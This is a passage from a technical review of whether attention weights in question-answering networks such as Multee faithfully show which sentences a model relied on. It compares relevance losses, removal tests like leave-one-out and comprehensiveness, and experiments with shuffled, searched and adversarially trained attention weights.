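πᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ))

These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the probability for every marked sentence can approach 1 and the loss can approach 0, however many sentences are marked. In the example with the unpredictable mark, the best values would be 1 for sentence 1 and 0.5 for each of the other two. *sigmoidF1* (2021) describes the same choice of loss for classifiers when an example can have several correct labels. A "one-versus-all" loss treats each label as a separate binary prediction, while a "pick-all-labels" loss can apply softmax cross-entropy once for each correct label.

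A model trained with sigmoids could still pass the same scores through softmax to get sentence weights. The gradient for each score is πₖ − yₖ, so training raises a marked sentence's score more when it is low than when it is high. If training adjusts the scores directly, the marked sentences' scores move closer together over time, and softmax gives them nearly equal weights. The sigmoid version would therefore also tend to spread attention, but with sigmoids the marked sentences don't compete for a fixed total during training.

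The Multee paper doesn't state which version of the loss it used. It describes a loss based on the relevance labels and the predicted weights αᵢ, which it defines with softmax, so the most literal reading is BCE on softmax weights. Anyone reproducing the results should check the code Trivedi and colleagues released, since the *R* ln *R* minimum applies only to BCE on softmax weights.

### Answer scores under the two losses

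Trivedi and colleagues compared the losses on the MultiRC development set. The precision and recall they report measure how well a model selects answer choices, not how well it finds the marked sentences. According to the dataset's website, *MultiRC*, a model isn't told how many choices are correct, so it can accept too few or too many. Precision is the share of accepted choices that are correct, and recall is the share of correct choices that the model accepts. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

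| Sentence weights | Precision | Recall | F1a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with attention-mass loss | 59.5 | 68.5 | 63.7 |
| Trained with BCE | 58.0 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| Trained without a relevance loss | – | – | 67.4 |
| All set to 1 | – | – | 67.3 |

The F1a of 63.7 follows from the published precision and recall, and the other three are the published values.

With the mass loss, the model scores 3.6 points lower than the version that ignores sentence weights. This difference is larger than any in the MultiRC ablation and well beyond the 1.3-point interval that the paper gives for baseline accuracy. Training on accurate marks made the answers worse with this loss and produced only a doubtful gain of 1.0 point with BCE.

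Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) reached a compatible conclusion in *What to Learn, and How*, using three datasets with human-marked evidence, including MultiRC. They found that predicting the marks as accurately as possible does not necessarily get the most answers right.

The drop in F1 comes entirely from recall, which is 14.7 points lower with the mass loss than with BCE. Precision is 1.5 points higher. For every 100 correct answer choices in the data, the model trained with the mass loss accepts about 115 choices, of which 68.5 are correct. The model trained with BCE accepts about 143, of which 83.2 are correct. Nearly half of the roughly 28 additional choices accepted with BCE are wrong.

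A general shift in the model's probabilities could produce this pattern. Multee accepts the choices whose probability is above a cut-off, so if the mass loss made all the probabilities slightly lower, the model would accept fewer choices and recall would fall, even if it used the same sentences as before. Comparing the two models at cut-offs where they accept the same number of choices would show whether one of them ranks the correct answers higher.

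The comparison may also reflect the strength of the loss as well as its form. In the five-sentence example, BCE changed the scores much more than the mass loss did, so the same λ can have very different effects. Liu and colleagues tuned λ on development data, choosing 0.3 for a large dataset and 1 for a small one. Trivedi and colleagues did no such tuning for any of their models. The mass loss might do better or worse at another strength. Here too, the paper gives only one result per version.

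### Neighboring and distant evidence

Trivedi and colleagues noticed that the model trained with BCE often gives weight to sentences near the marked ones. In the Kelsby passage, the sentence about the brother's bees might get some weight because it stands between the two sentences that matter. They suggest that the model has learned to use information from neighboring sentences through the BiLSTM in its relevance module, and that this is useful for understanding passages. More than 60% of MultiRC's development questions have at least one pair of adjacent marked sentences.

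The same pattern has simpler explanations. The BiLSTM may give neighbors similar vectors and therefore similar scores. And if marked sentences often come in adjacent pairs, a sentence next to a marked one has a good chance of being marked too. As in the example with the unpredictable mark, BCE then favors giving it some weight in case it is marked. The model also uses the BiLSTM's output only to compute the weights, so weight on the bees sentence brings in more of that sentence's own vector, which may not help answer the question. Training Multee with BCE but without this BiLSTM would help separate the explanations. If the weight still spread to neighbors, the loss would be the more likely cause.

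Trivedi and colleagues describe the opposite failure, which occurs when the marked sentences are far apart. The model concentrates on the most relevant sentence and misses the others, so it gets the question wrong if one of the others contains the answer. In a longer version of the Kelsby passage, for example, the sentence about where the workshop stands might come twenty sentences after the one about Ruth Amsel. A model that put nearly all its attention on the sentence about Amsel would have almost none left for the only sentence that names the town.

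They attribute this failure to the difficulty of carrying information across long distances in the BiLSTM. This is plausible, and the loss is an unlikely cause. A weight of 0.01 on a marked sentence adds 4.6 to BCE, so training strongly discourages such misses. But in a new passage, without the marks, the model apparently fails to recognize the distant sentence as relevant. The paper gives one example of the problem and doesn't count how often it occurs.

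### Did the model use fewer sentences?

Trivedi and colleagues say recall is lower because the model with peaked attention uses information from fewer but highly relevant sentences. They say BCE lets the model attend to more of the relevant sentences and so find more of the correct answers.

The researchers measured precision and recall, but they show the attention weights for only a single question under each loss. The gradients are a good reason to expect similar patterns for other questions, but a simple statistic, such as the average of the largest weight in each passage, would have shown how general the patterns are. The claim that the model uses fewer sentences is inferred from the weights, and the researchers didn't check it by removing text. A sentence with little weight can still influence Multee's answer through word vectors that the attention weights don't scale, so peaked attention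 doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on only one or two sentences.

Some evidence from another model fits their explanation. *Why do you think that?* (2020) tested BERT, a transformer, on MultiRC validation passages after deleting all the sentences marked as evidence. The trained model then rejected most answer choices, accepting only 28.4% of the correct ones while still rejecting 81.8% of the incorrect ones. If Multee behaves similarly, a version that takes in less of the evidence should accept fewer choices and lose recall, as the version trained with the mass loss did.

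But deleting every marked sentence is much more drastic than giving some of them a low weight, and BERT is a different network. A direct test would be to delete the marked sentences one at a time for both versions of Multee. If Trivedi and colleagues are right, deleting a marked sentence with little weight should barely change the confidence of the version trained with the mass loss, while deleting any marked sentence should lower the confidence of the version trained with BCE.

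## Does removing highly weighted text change the answer?

If a model relies most on the text with the highest attention weights, deleting that text should change its answer more than deleting anything else. Researchers have tested this on several question-answering models since 2019 and mostly found only a weak link between the attention weight of text and how much the model relied on it. Methods that alter the input identified influential text better than attention did. But most of these experiments ranked single words instead of sentences, and the effect of a deletion can be hard to interpret.

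### Three ways to measure a removal

The simplest test, called leave-one-out, deletes one piece of text at a time. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measured the effect as the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the deletion:

LOOᵢ = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − p₋ᵢ(a)|

Here *p(a)* is the probability of answer *a* with the full passage, and *p₋ᵢ(a)* is its probability without piece *i*. The factor of ½ is needed because the sum counts twice any probability that moves from one answer to another.

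The other two tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, apply to a set of pieces *R*, such as the sentences with the highest weights. DeYoung and colleagues define them using the probability *p* of the answer that the model originally chose:

comprehensiveness = p(full passage) − p(passage without R)

sufficiency = p(full passage) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence without *R*. A low sufficiency score is good because it means *R* alone supports the answer about as well as the whole passage.

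Suppose a model chooses among ten towns and gives these probabilities for the Kelsby passage:

| Text the model sees | Probability of "Kelsby" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 0.90 | – |
| Without sentence 1 (Amsel, workshop) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Without sentence 3 (workshop, Kelsby) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Without sentence 4 (opening hours) | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Without sentences 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
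| Sentences 1 and 3 only | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Together, sentences 1 and 3 have a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.02, both good scores. In the leave-one-out test, however, sentence 3 matters four times as much as sentence 1, although both have a weight of 0.45. The total variation distance ignores the direction of a change, so it gives sentence 4 an importance of at least 0.02 even though the model is more confident without it.

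Researchers still use leave-one-out on today's language models. Since these models write free-form answers, researchers usually measure how far the log probability of the response falls, as in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). On this scale, deleting sentence 1 causes a fall of 0.25 and deleting sentence 3 a fall of 2.20. The test needs a separate run of the model for every deleted piece, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the effects, with guarantees on its accuracy if the model meets a condition called stability. It reports accurate estimates for a small Llama model.

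### Attention and leave-one-out importance

Jain and Wallace asked whether removing words with more attention changes the output more. They trained networks that pass the text through a BiLSTM and then combine the word vectors in a single attention step. Their data included two question-answering datasets: CNN news articles with questions that ask for a missing name, and the first three bAbI tasks, which require one, two and three supporting statements.

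They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's input.

| Dataset | Average words | BiLSTM accuracy | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
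|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The last three columns give the average tau between attention and each measure. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.16 means that attention and leave-one-out agree on the order of 58% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The model answered every test question correctly on the first bAbI task, so wrong answers can't explain the low tau of 0.23 there. They could explain the result on the second task, where the model got fewer than half the questions right.

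The averaging encoder, a simpler network, computes each word's vector from that word alone. Its attention matches the gradients much better, but the encoder answers the questions markedly worse. Part of the match arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In a network that sums separate word vectors in proportion to their weights, each word's gradient then contains that word's weight as a factor.

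### The objection about unimportant words

Kendall's tau can be low even when attention correctly ranks every word that affects the answer, because tau counts all pairs of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose a passage has 100 words, only five of them affect the answer, and attention ranks those five at the top in the right order. If the order of the other 95 is random, 485 of the 4,950 pairs are sure to agree and the rest cancel out on average, so tau averages about 0.10.

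Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from unimportant words could lower the agreement between attention and leave-one-out, but they argue that noise alone should not produce two differences they found. The same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet gradients agree with leave-one-out better than attention does, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention also agrees with leave-one-out better in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average over all their datasets.

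This reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Leave-one-out and gradients both measure how the output changes with the input, so they may agree even about the tiny effects of unimportant words. Attention weights could fail to reflect those effects and still identify the words that matter. Jain and Wallace themselves allow that attention may agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

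### Deleting the highest-ranked words

Comprehensiveness avoids much of this problem because it depends on the top-ranked words. The drops in confidence that DeYoung and colleagues measured on MultiRC, mentioned earlier, are comprehensiveness scores. Their network runs the text through BERT and an LSTM before a single attention step. They also tested a gradient-based ranking and measured sufficiency.

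| Ranking of words | Agreement with marked evidence (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when the marked words rank near the top. LIME may lead in comprehensiveness partly because it also uses altered inputs, but the gradient method doesn't remove any words and still scores more than twice as high as attention.

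Gradients and LIME both have higher comprehensiveness than attention in all seven ERASER datasets. The gap between attention and random words varies by dataset. On movie reviews, attention scores 0.129 and random words score 0.058, so their near-tie on MultiRC doesn't hold for every task.

On MultiRC, attention does better than gradients on sufficiency but much worse on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show why such reversals are possible. Comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depends on the chosen text, while sufficiency tests whether the chosen text alone can support the answer. They recommend choosing a test according to what the explanation is supposed to claim. Reading a high weight as "the model relied on this sentence" is a claim about dependence, so comprehensiveness and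 leave-one-out are the closer tests.

The MultiRC scores are limited evidence about sentence weights for two reasons. The network learned its attention from the answers alone, so the scores can't show what a relevance loss on marked evidence would have done. They also concern single words, whose vectors can carry information from neighboring words, as in Multee. In "The Fenner workshop stands in Kelsby", the vector for "stands" might carry the name of the town. Deleting "stands" would then change little, and a high weight on it would look unfaithful even though the weight was in the right sentence. A fairer test would add up the weights within each sentence and delete whole sentences.

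### Attention on whole facts

Sydorova, Poerner and Roth came closer to such a test in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019). They studied a memory network that fills in a missing name using stored facts, which are either sentences or database entries that link two things. Each fact has its own vectors and its own attention weight, as in the memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, so the facts don't mix before the attention step. The network repeats that step three times.

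The researchers compared attention with LIME and with input perturbation, a form of leave-one-out that deletes one fact and records how far the chosen answer's score falls. To test which method found the facts behind an answer, they added fake facts, made by taking the facts for an unrelated question and replacing the names with names from the current one. For a question about Walt Disney, one fake fact read "The Libertarian is a Disney political party created in 1971." They kept only questions that the model still answered correctly with the fake facts present and could not answer from the fake facts alone. A method scored a hit if it ranked a real fact highest.

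| Method | Share of hits | Score in the human study |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first step | 0.69 | – |
| Attention, third step | 0.80 | – |
| Attention, average of the steps | 0.78 | 0.386 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.476 |
| Input perturbation | 0.97 | 0.524 |
| Random choice | 0.55 | – |

The hits come from 2,661 questions. Attention does better than chance here, but even in the third step the most heavily weighted fact is fake for one question in five. This is stronger evidence against the weights than the MultiRC scores, because the network doesn't mix the facts beforehand, so content from a neighboring fact can't explain a misplaced weight. The test assumes that a correct answer comes from the real facts. A fake fact could affect the answer in combination with a real one, so a high weight on it would not be entirely wrong in that case.

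In the human study, 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals completed 600 comparisons between the original model, with an F1 of 40, and a poorly trained version with an F1 of 23. Each comparison showed one question that both models had answered identically, and the five facts that a method ranked highest for each model. Participants chose the list that explained the answer better. A score above 0.5 means they tended to favor the original model's list.

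With attention, participants preferred the weaker model's list in 49.5% of comparisons and the better model's in 19.5%. Input perturbation scored slightly better than 0.5, but mainly because participants could seldom tell the lists apart. They answered "difficult to say" 73% of the time, and the two lists were identical in 120 of the 200 comparisons. Attention did significantly worse than both input perturbation and LIME, which did not differ significantly from each other.

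Sydorova and colleagues note that both experiments rank the methods in the same order, and take this as support for the fake-fact test. But the experiments measure different things. Participants judged how convincing the lists were without knowing what either model would do if a fact were missing, so their votes don't measure faithfulness. The votes do show that attention can make a worse model look more reasonable, which is a practical reason for caution.

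### When the shortened text is unnatural

A deletion may change the answer only because the shortened text is unlike the training data. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) discusses a gentler test that randomly blanks out word vectors. Each word's score is its probability of being kept, or of being blanked out when the test removes important words.

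They found that this version is also flawed, because a method that gives high scores on average keeps more words and may do better for that reason alone. Raw attention weights would have the opposite problem. They add up to 1, so the test would keep an average of only one word per passage, however long the passage was. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

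Deleting whole sentences disrupts a passage less than deleting scattered words, because the remaining text is still grammatical. But the deletion changes the attention on that text. In the earlier example of a model that uses only the name of the town, removing sentence 1 raised the weight on sentence 3 from 0.45 to 0.81, and support for "Kelsby" rose with it. A measure that ignores the direction of the change would count sentence 1 as important. Huang and Chan therefore run their tests both with recalculated attention and with attention fixed at its original values. With fixed weights, removing sentence 1 would leave support for "Kelsby" at 0.45, which correctly shows that this model doesn't use the sentence.

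The unnatural texts also make the scores open to manipulation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a developer can greatly raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions on ordinary text.

### When two sentences give the same information

To illustrate the redundancy problem raised earlier, suppose the Kelsby passage had a sixth sentence, "Kelsby is home to the Fenner workshop." Deleting only this sentence or only sentence 3 would leave the probability of "Kelsby" at 0.90, so each would have a leave-one-out importance of 0. Deleting both would lower the probability to 0.10. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, a formula that needs only one of two inputs.

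Repetition can also make comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank sentences differently. In the six-sentence passage, removing sentence 1 lowers the probability to 0.70, so its comprehensiveness is 0.20, compared with 0 for sentence 3. By this test, sentence 1 is the better explanation. But if the model sees only sentence 1, it has no town to choose and gives "Kelsby" a probability of 0.10. If it sees only sentence 3, it can guess, and the probability is 0.70. The sufficiency scores are therefore 0.80 for sentence 1 and 0.20 for sentence 3. Lower is better, so sufficiency favors sentence 3.

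Some researchers think repeated text should score 0. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose scoring each piece of text by the information it adds to everything else, so that repeating an instruction doesn't make it seem more important. In their example, a person gets the same directions from A and B and different ones from C, and they say most of the credit should go to A. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score 0 under their measure, so A would get no credit. Scoring duplicates 0 is sensible for deciding which text could be cut, but poor for identifying where the model got its answer.

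Deleting sentences in groups solves the problem but requires many more runs of the model. A MultiRC paragraph of 14 sentences has 91 pairs and 16,384 possible subsets. LIME tests only a random sample of subsets. In the version that Sydorova and colleagues used, each fact has a 50% chance of being present. If the other sentences made no difference, this procedure would give sentences 3 and 6 an importance of about 0.40 each, because either one raises the probability by 0.80 in the half of cases where the other is missing.

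Deleting text may also have little effect on a large language model's answer because the model learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* uses this to sort the pieces of a text, treating a piece as mostly learned in training if it accounts for less than an equal share of the total fall. That inference could be wrong when the text repeats itself, because deleting one copy of an unfamiliar fact could have no effect while the other copy remains.

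### What sufficiency measures

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured sufficiency, or how well the marked words in a text support a model's prediction by themselves, compared with the full text. The words were marked by people or taken from existing word labels. The researchers tested four small transformers on classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and expected them to do better on texts whose marked words were sufficient. Instead, three of the four models were right more often on the 10% of texts whose marked words were least sufficient than on the 10% whose marked words were most sufficient.

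They conclude that sufficiency reflects how much the surrounding text affects the prediction, not how strong the marked evidence is, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". In one of their examples, a film review, the context works against the evidence, because the words "the greatest family-oriented" make a positive verdict more likely alone than within the whole sentence. Likewise, the negative sufficiency of LIME's words on MultiRC means that the model was more confident with only those words than with the full passage.

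Part of their result may follow from how the score is calculated. They measured the probability of the correct label, and when a model gets a text wrong, that probability is usually already too low to fall much further, so these texts rarely get high scores. Their interpretation doesn't depend on this correlation, however. The score is a difference between two probabilities, and a value near 0 can mean that the marked text fully supports the answer or that neither version of the text supports it at all.

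### Comparing scores between models

Comprehensiveness also depends on how many pieces of text a model uses. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models that add up four inputs. One gives them shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They delete the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the total fall in output after each step. The first model's output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four steps, for an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. Both rankings of the inputs are perfectly faithful, but the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs.

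In tests on short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and raw scores from different models aren't comparable. Comparisons of methods within one model are much more reliable, because correcting for the limits rarely changed the methods' order. The four MultiRC rankings all come from a single network, so attention's low rank among them remains valid.

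The correction would matter for a removal test on the two versions of Multee. If the attention-mass loss makes the network rely on fewer sentences, the version trained with it would tend to get a higher comprehensiveness score than the BCE version, even if the sentence weights were equally faithful in both. Edin and colleagues correct for this by searching for the deletion orders that give the highest and lowest possible scores, then placing the observed score between them. For a paragraph of 14 sentences, their faster search would take roughly 1,000 model runs per answer choice, which is practical for a network of Multee's size.

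## Can different attention weights give the same answer?

Another way to test attention is to change the weights without changing the text. If a model gives the same answer when its attention is on quite different sentences, the original weights are weaker evidence of what it relied on. Jain and Wallace ran two such experiments and found that these alternatives often exist. Other researchers objected to the method, and later results suggest that question answering leaves much less room for alternative weights than text classification does.

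### Shuffling the weights

In their first experiment, Jain and Wallace ran a trained network up to the attention step and kept the word vectors fixed. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words and recomputed the answer, 100 times for each question. They recorded the median total variation distance between the new answer probabilities and the original ones.

Shuffling the attention weights barely changed the output in many cases, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. The results appear as plots, without averages. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the plot for the CNN news questions differs from most of the others, because shuffling tends to change the output there.

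In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured how changing the attention weights affected accuracy in similar networks. They also trained versions in which every word always had the same weight.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Weights shuffled | Equal weights in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 63.4 | 8.6 | 32.6 |
| bAbI 1 | 96.1 | 28.3 | 51.7 |
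| bAbI 2 | 95.8 | 27.5 | 48.4 |
| bAbI 3 | 92.8 | 26.1 | 44.4 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 75.7 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

Shuffling the attention weights changed at least two-thirds of the bAbI answers and more than half of the CNN answers, but it lowered the score on film reviews by only five points.

The design of the networks explains much of this difference. In Jain and Wallace's equations, the network encodes the passage and the question separately, then computes the answer from the weighted sum of the passage's word vectors. The question affects only the attention weights, so with equal weights the network would give the same answer to every question about a passage. The SNLI result fits this explanation. The task is to compare two sentences, and accuracy with equal weights is 33.9%, about what guessing would achieve with three equally common labels. A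 film review comes with no question, so equal weights don't remove any comparable information.

Multee's sentence vectors already contain information about the question, which may be why setting all its weights to 1 lowered its scores much less.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the reasoning behind the output in tasks with two texts. Shuffling the weights can't establish this, because it changes all of them at once. The hypothetical model that answers "Kelsby" using only the town's name would also fail after most shuffles, since sentence 3 would usually lose its weight, but the model's weight of 0.45 on sentence 1 would still be misleading.

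### Searching for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace's second experiment looks for the alternative that differs most from the original weights without changing the output by more than a set tolerance. For question answering, they allowed a total variation distance of 0.05. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m)

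Here *m* is the average of the two sets, and KL is the divergence used in some relevance losses. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets.

The Kelsby passage shows what such a search can reveal. The two hypothetical models from earlier have identical weights, but the first needs both facts and the second uses only the town. If support for "Kelsby" may change by at most 0.05, these are the most different weights each model allows:

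| Sentence | Original weights | Model that needs both facts | Model that uses only the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Amsel, workshop) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 (bees) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 (workshop, Kelsby) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 (opening hours) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (wooden cases) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| JSD from the original | – | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Moving all of the second model's attention weight from sentence 1 to the sentence about bees doesn't change its answer, which correctly exposes the shortcut. In a simple model like this, a search for alternative weights can find the same error as a removal test.

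In real networks, Jain and Wallace found alternative weights with a high JSD for many examples. They expected these to be rarer when attention was peaked, but the trend was weak. In every dataset, including CNN and bAbI, many examples had one heavily weighted word, yet very different weights gave effectively the same output. Peaked attention, such as the attention-mass loss produces in Multee, therefore does little to rule out very different weights that give the same answer.

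However, their printed examples from question answering are weaker evidence against attention than the JSD suggests. As Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed, the alternative weights in these examples pick out another occurrence of the correct word. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The attention moves from one "garden" to the other, and the output changes by only 0.003. In the CNN example, it moves between two mentions of the same government minister, and the output changes by 0.005.

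Even this small move matters for sentence weights, because the two mentions of the garden are in different sentences and only one of those sentences is about Sandra. A reader cannot tell from the answer which sentence the network used. But putting weight on John's sentence works only because he is also in the garden. If he had gone to the kitchen, that weight would favor the wrong answer. The search treats each question separately, so it doesn't check whether a way of assigning attention would work for other stories.

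### Setting sentence weights to zero

Some of the networks studied in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) are closer to the case of sentence weights, because they combine the words of each sentence into a vector and then apply attention to the sentences. Serrano and Smith set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. They compared the effect of doing this to the sentence with the highest weight and to another chosen at random.

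| Dataset | Average sentences | Decision changes without the top sentence | Decision changes without a random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The sentence with the highest attention weight clearly matters more than a random one, but the network reached the same decision without it in at least 85% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over the text. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic.

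This explanation limits how far the result applies to reading comprehension. All four tasks are text classification, where the network assigns a topic or a rating to the whole text. Only one sentence in the Kelsby passage names a town, so setting that sentence's weight to zero should change the answer far more often than in those tasks.

To account for repeated evidence, Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, which orders items by how quickly the network's confidence in its decision would rise as each item's attention weight increased. In every network that mixed information between items before the attention step, the gradient ranking changed the decision after fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts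 as the attention ranking did.

In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better, and decisions changed after far fewer removals. Recurrent networks such as BiLSTMs seem to copy the useful information into many vectors, so the decision stays the same when some of those vectors lose their weight. The test therefore measures only how much the model relies on a sentence's vector, and the model may still use information from that sentence through other vectors.

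Serrano and Smith describe this as the lowest standard attention could be expected to meet, because the test ignores everything that happens before the attention step. The attention ranking often failed even this test, which is a good reason not to treat the top few sentences as the basis for a decision.

### The objections to swapping weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance, but they disputed the experiments that used alternative attention weights.

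Wiegreffe and Pinter first argue that attention weights depend on the component that computes them, which was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any single network, with one fixed set of parameters, would produce those weights. The garden example illustrates the problem, since a network that put its attention weight on John's sentence to find Sandra would usually be wrong.

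They also argue that an alternative explanation doesn't refute the original, because attention offers an explanation, which need not be the only one. A binary classifier outputs a single number, while an average IMDB review has 179 words whose weights can vary. Many combinations of those weights will inevitably give the same number, but the network still computed one particular combination.

The second argument depends on what a reader takes a high weight to mean. It could mean that the answer would have been different without the sentence, which is how a removal test defines reliance. Alternative weights that give the same answer with no weight on the sentence are evidence against that claim, though incomplete evidence because other vectors may contain the same information. Alternative weights are no objection if a high weight means only that the network gave the sentence a large share in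 its calculation. Jain and Wallace later acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely ones for the attention component to produce, and that an output may have several plausible explanations.

### Training a network to attend elsewhere

A fairer test, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, is to train a whole new network that gives the same outputs as the original but different attention weights. For each text, their adversarial network minimizes

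TVD(new output, original output) − λ × KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

where TVD is the total variation distance. A larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. They tested this on four binary classification tasks. Two use hospital records to identify diabetes or the type of anemia, and two use film reviews to identify a positive or negative opinion. These are the best results with an average JSD above 0.4:

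| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversarial network | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

So a single network used for all the texts can classify about as well as the original while attending to substantially different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, but they found that choosing weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how freely the weights can vary.

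They also trained the original network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary. The weights stayed fairly similar on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable. This variation is a useful baseline, but it is also a reason for caution when reading weights from a single trained network, since another training run might have highlighted different words.

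In their last test, they checked whether the weights contain useful information. They built a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbors, then combined the words using weights from various sources. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
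| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original network's weights helped the simple network more than equal weights or the weights it learned for itself. The adversarial weights were much worse on every task except anemia, where they differed less from the original weights than on the other tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain meaningful information about which words matter, and that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations.

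The first conclusion is well supported for these tasks. But a word can be useful to the simple network even if the original network didn't rely on it, so the test is better evidence that the weights mark informative words than that they are faithful. The adversarial row also shows that a network can perform well without informative weights, although this network had been trained to produce unusual ones. With the setting used here, the IMDB adversary had an F1 of 0.905 on its own, about the same as the original. The simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights.

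Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful account. They add that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for the one true account hesitate. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of their work, cautions against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to test each task and setting separately.

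### The adversary on question answering

Wiegreffe and Pinter experimented only with binary classification and left question answering to future work. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, also tried the adversarial training on bAbI and entailment. They report that it did not seem to produce different attention weights for these tasks, so they used it only for classification.

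This failure would make sense if the question can affect the answer only through the weights. An adversarial network would then have to attend to other words that reveal the answer, using the same parameters for every question. In a bAbI story, few words besides the right place name reveal it. The drop in accuracy after shuffling also supports this explanation. But Wen and colleagues devote one sentence to the failure and give no figures or settings, so a different λ or longer training might have succeeded. Their result also doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace's, whose search had to find an alternative for only one question at a time.

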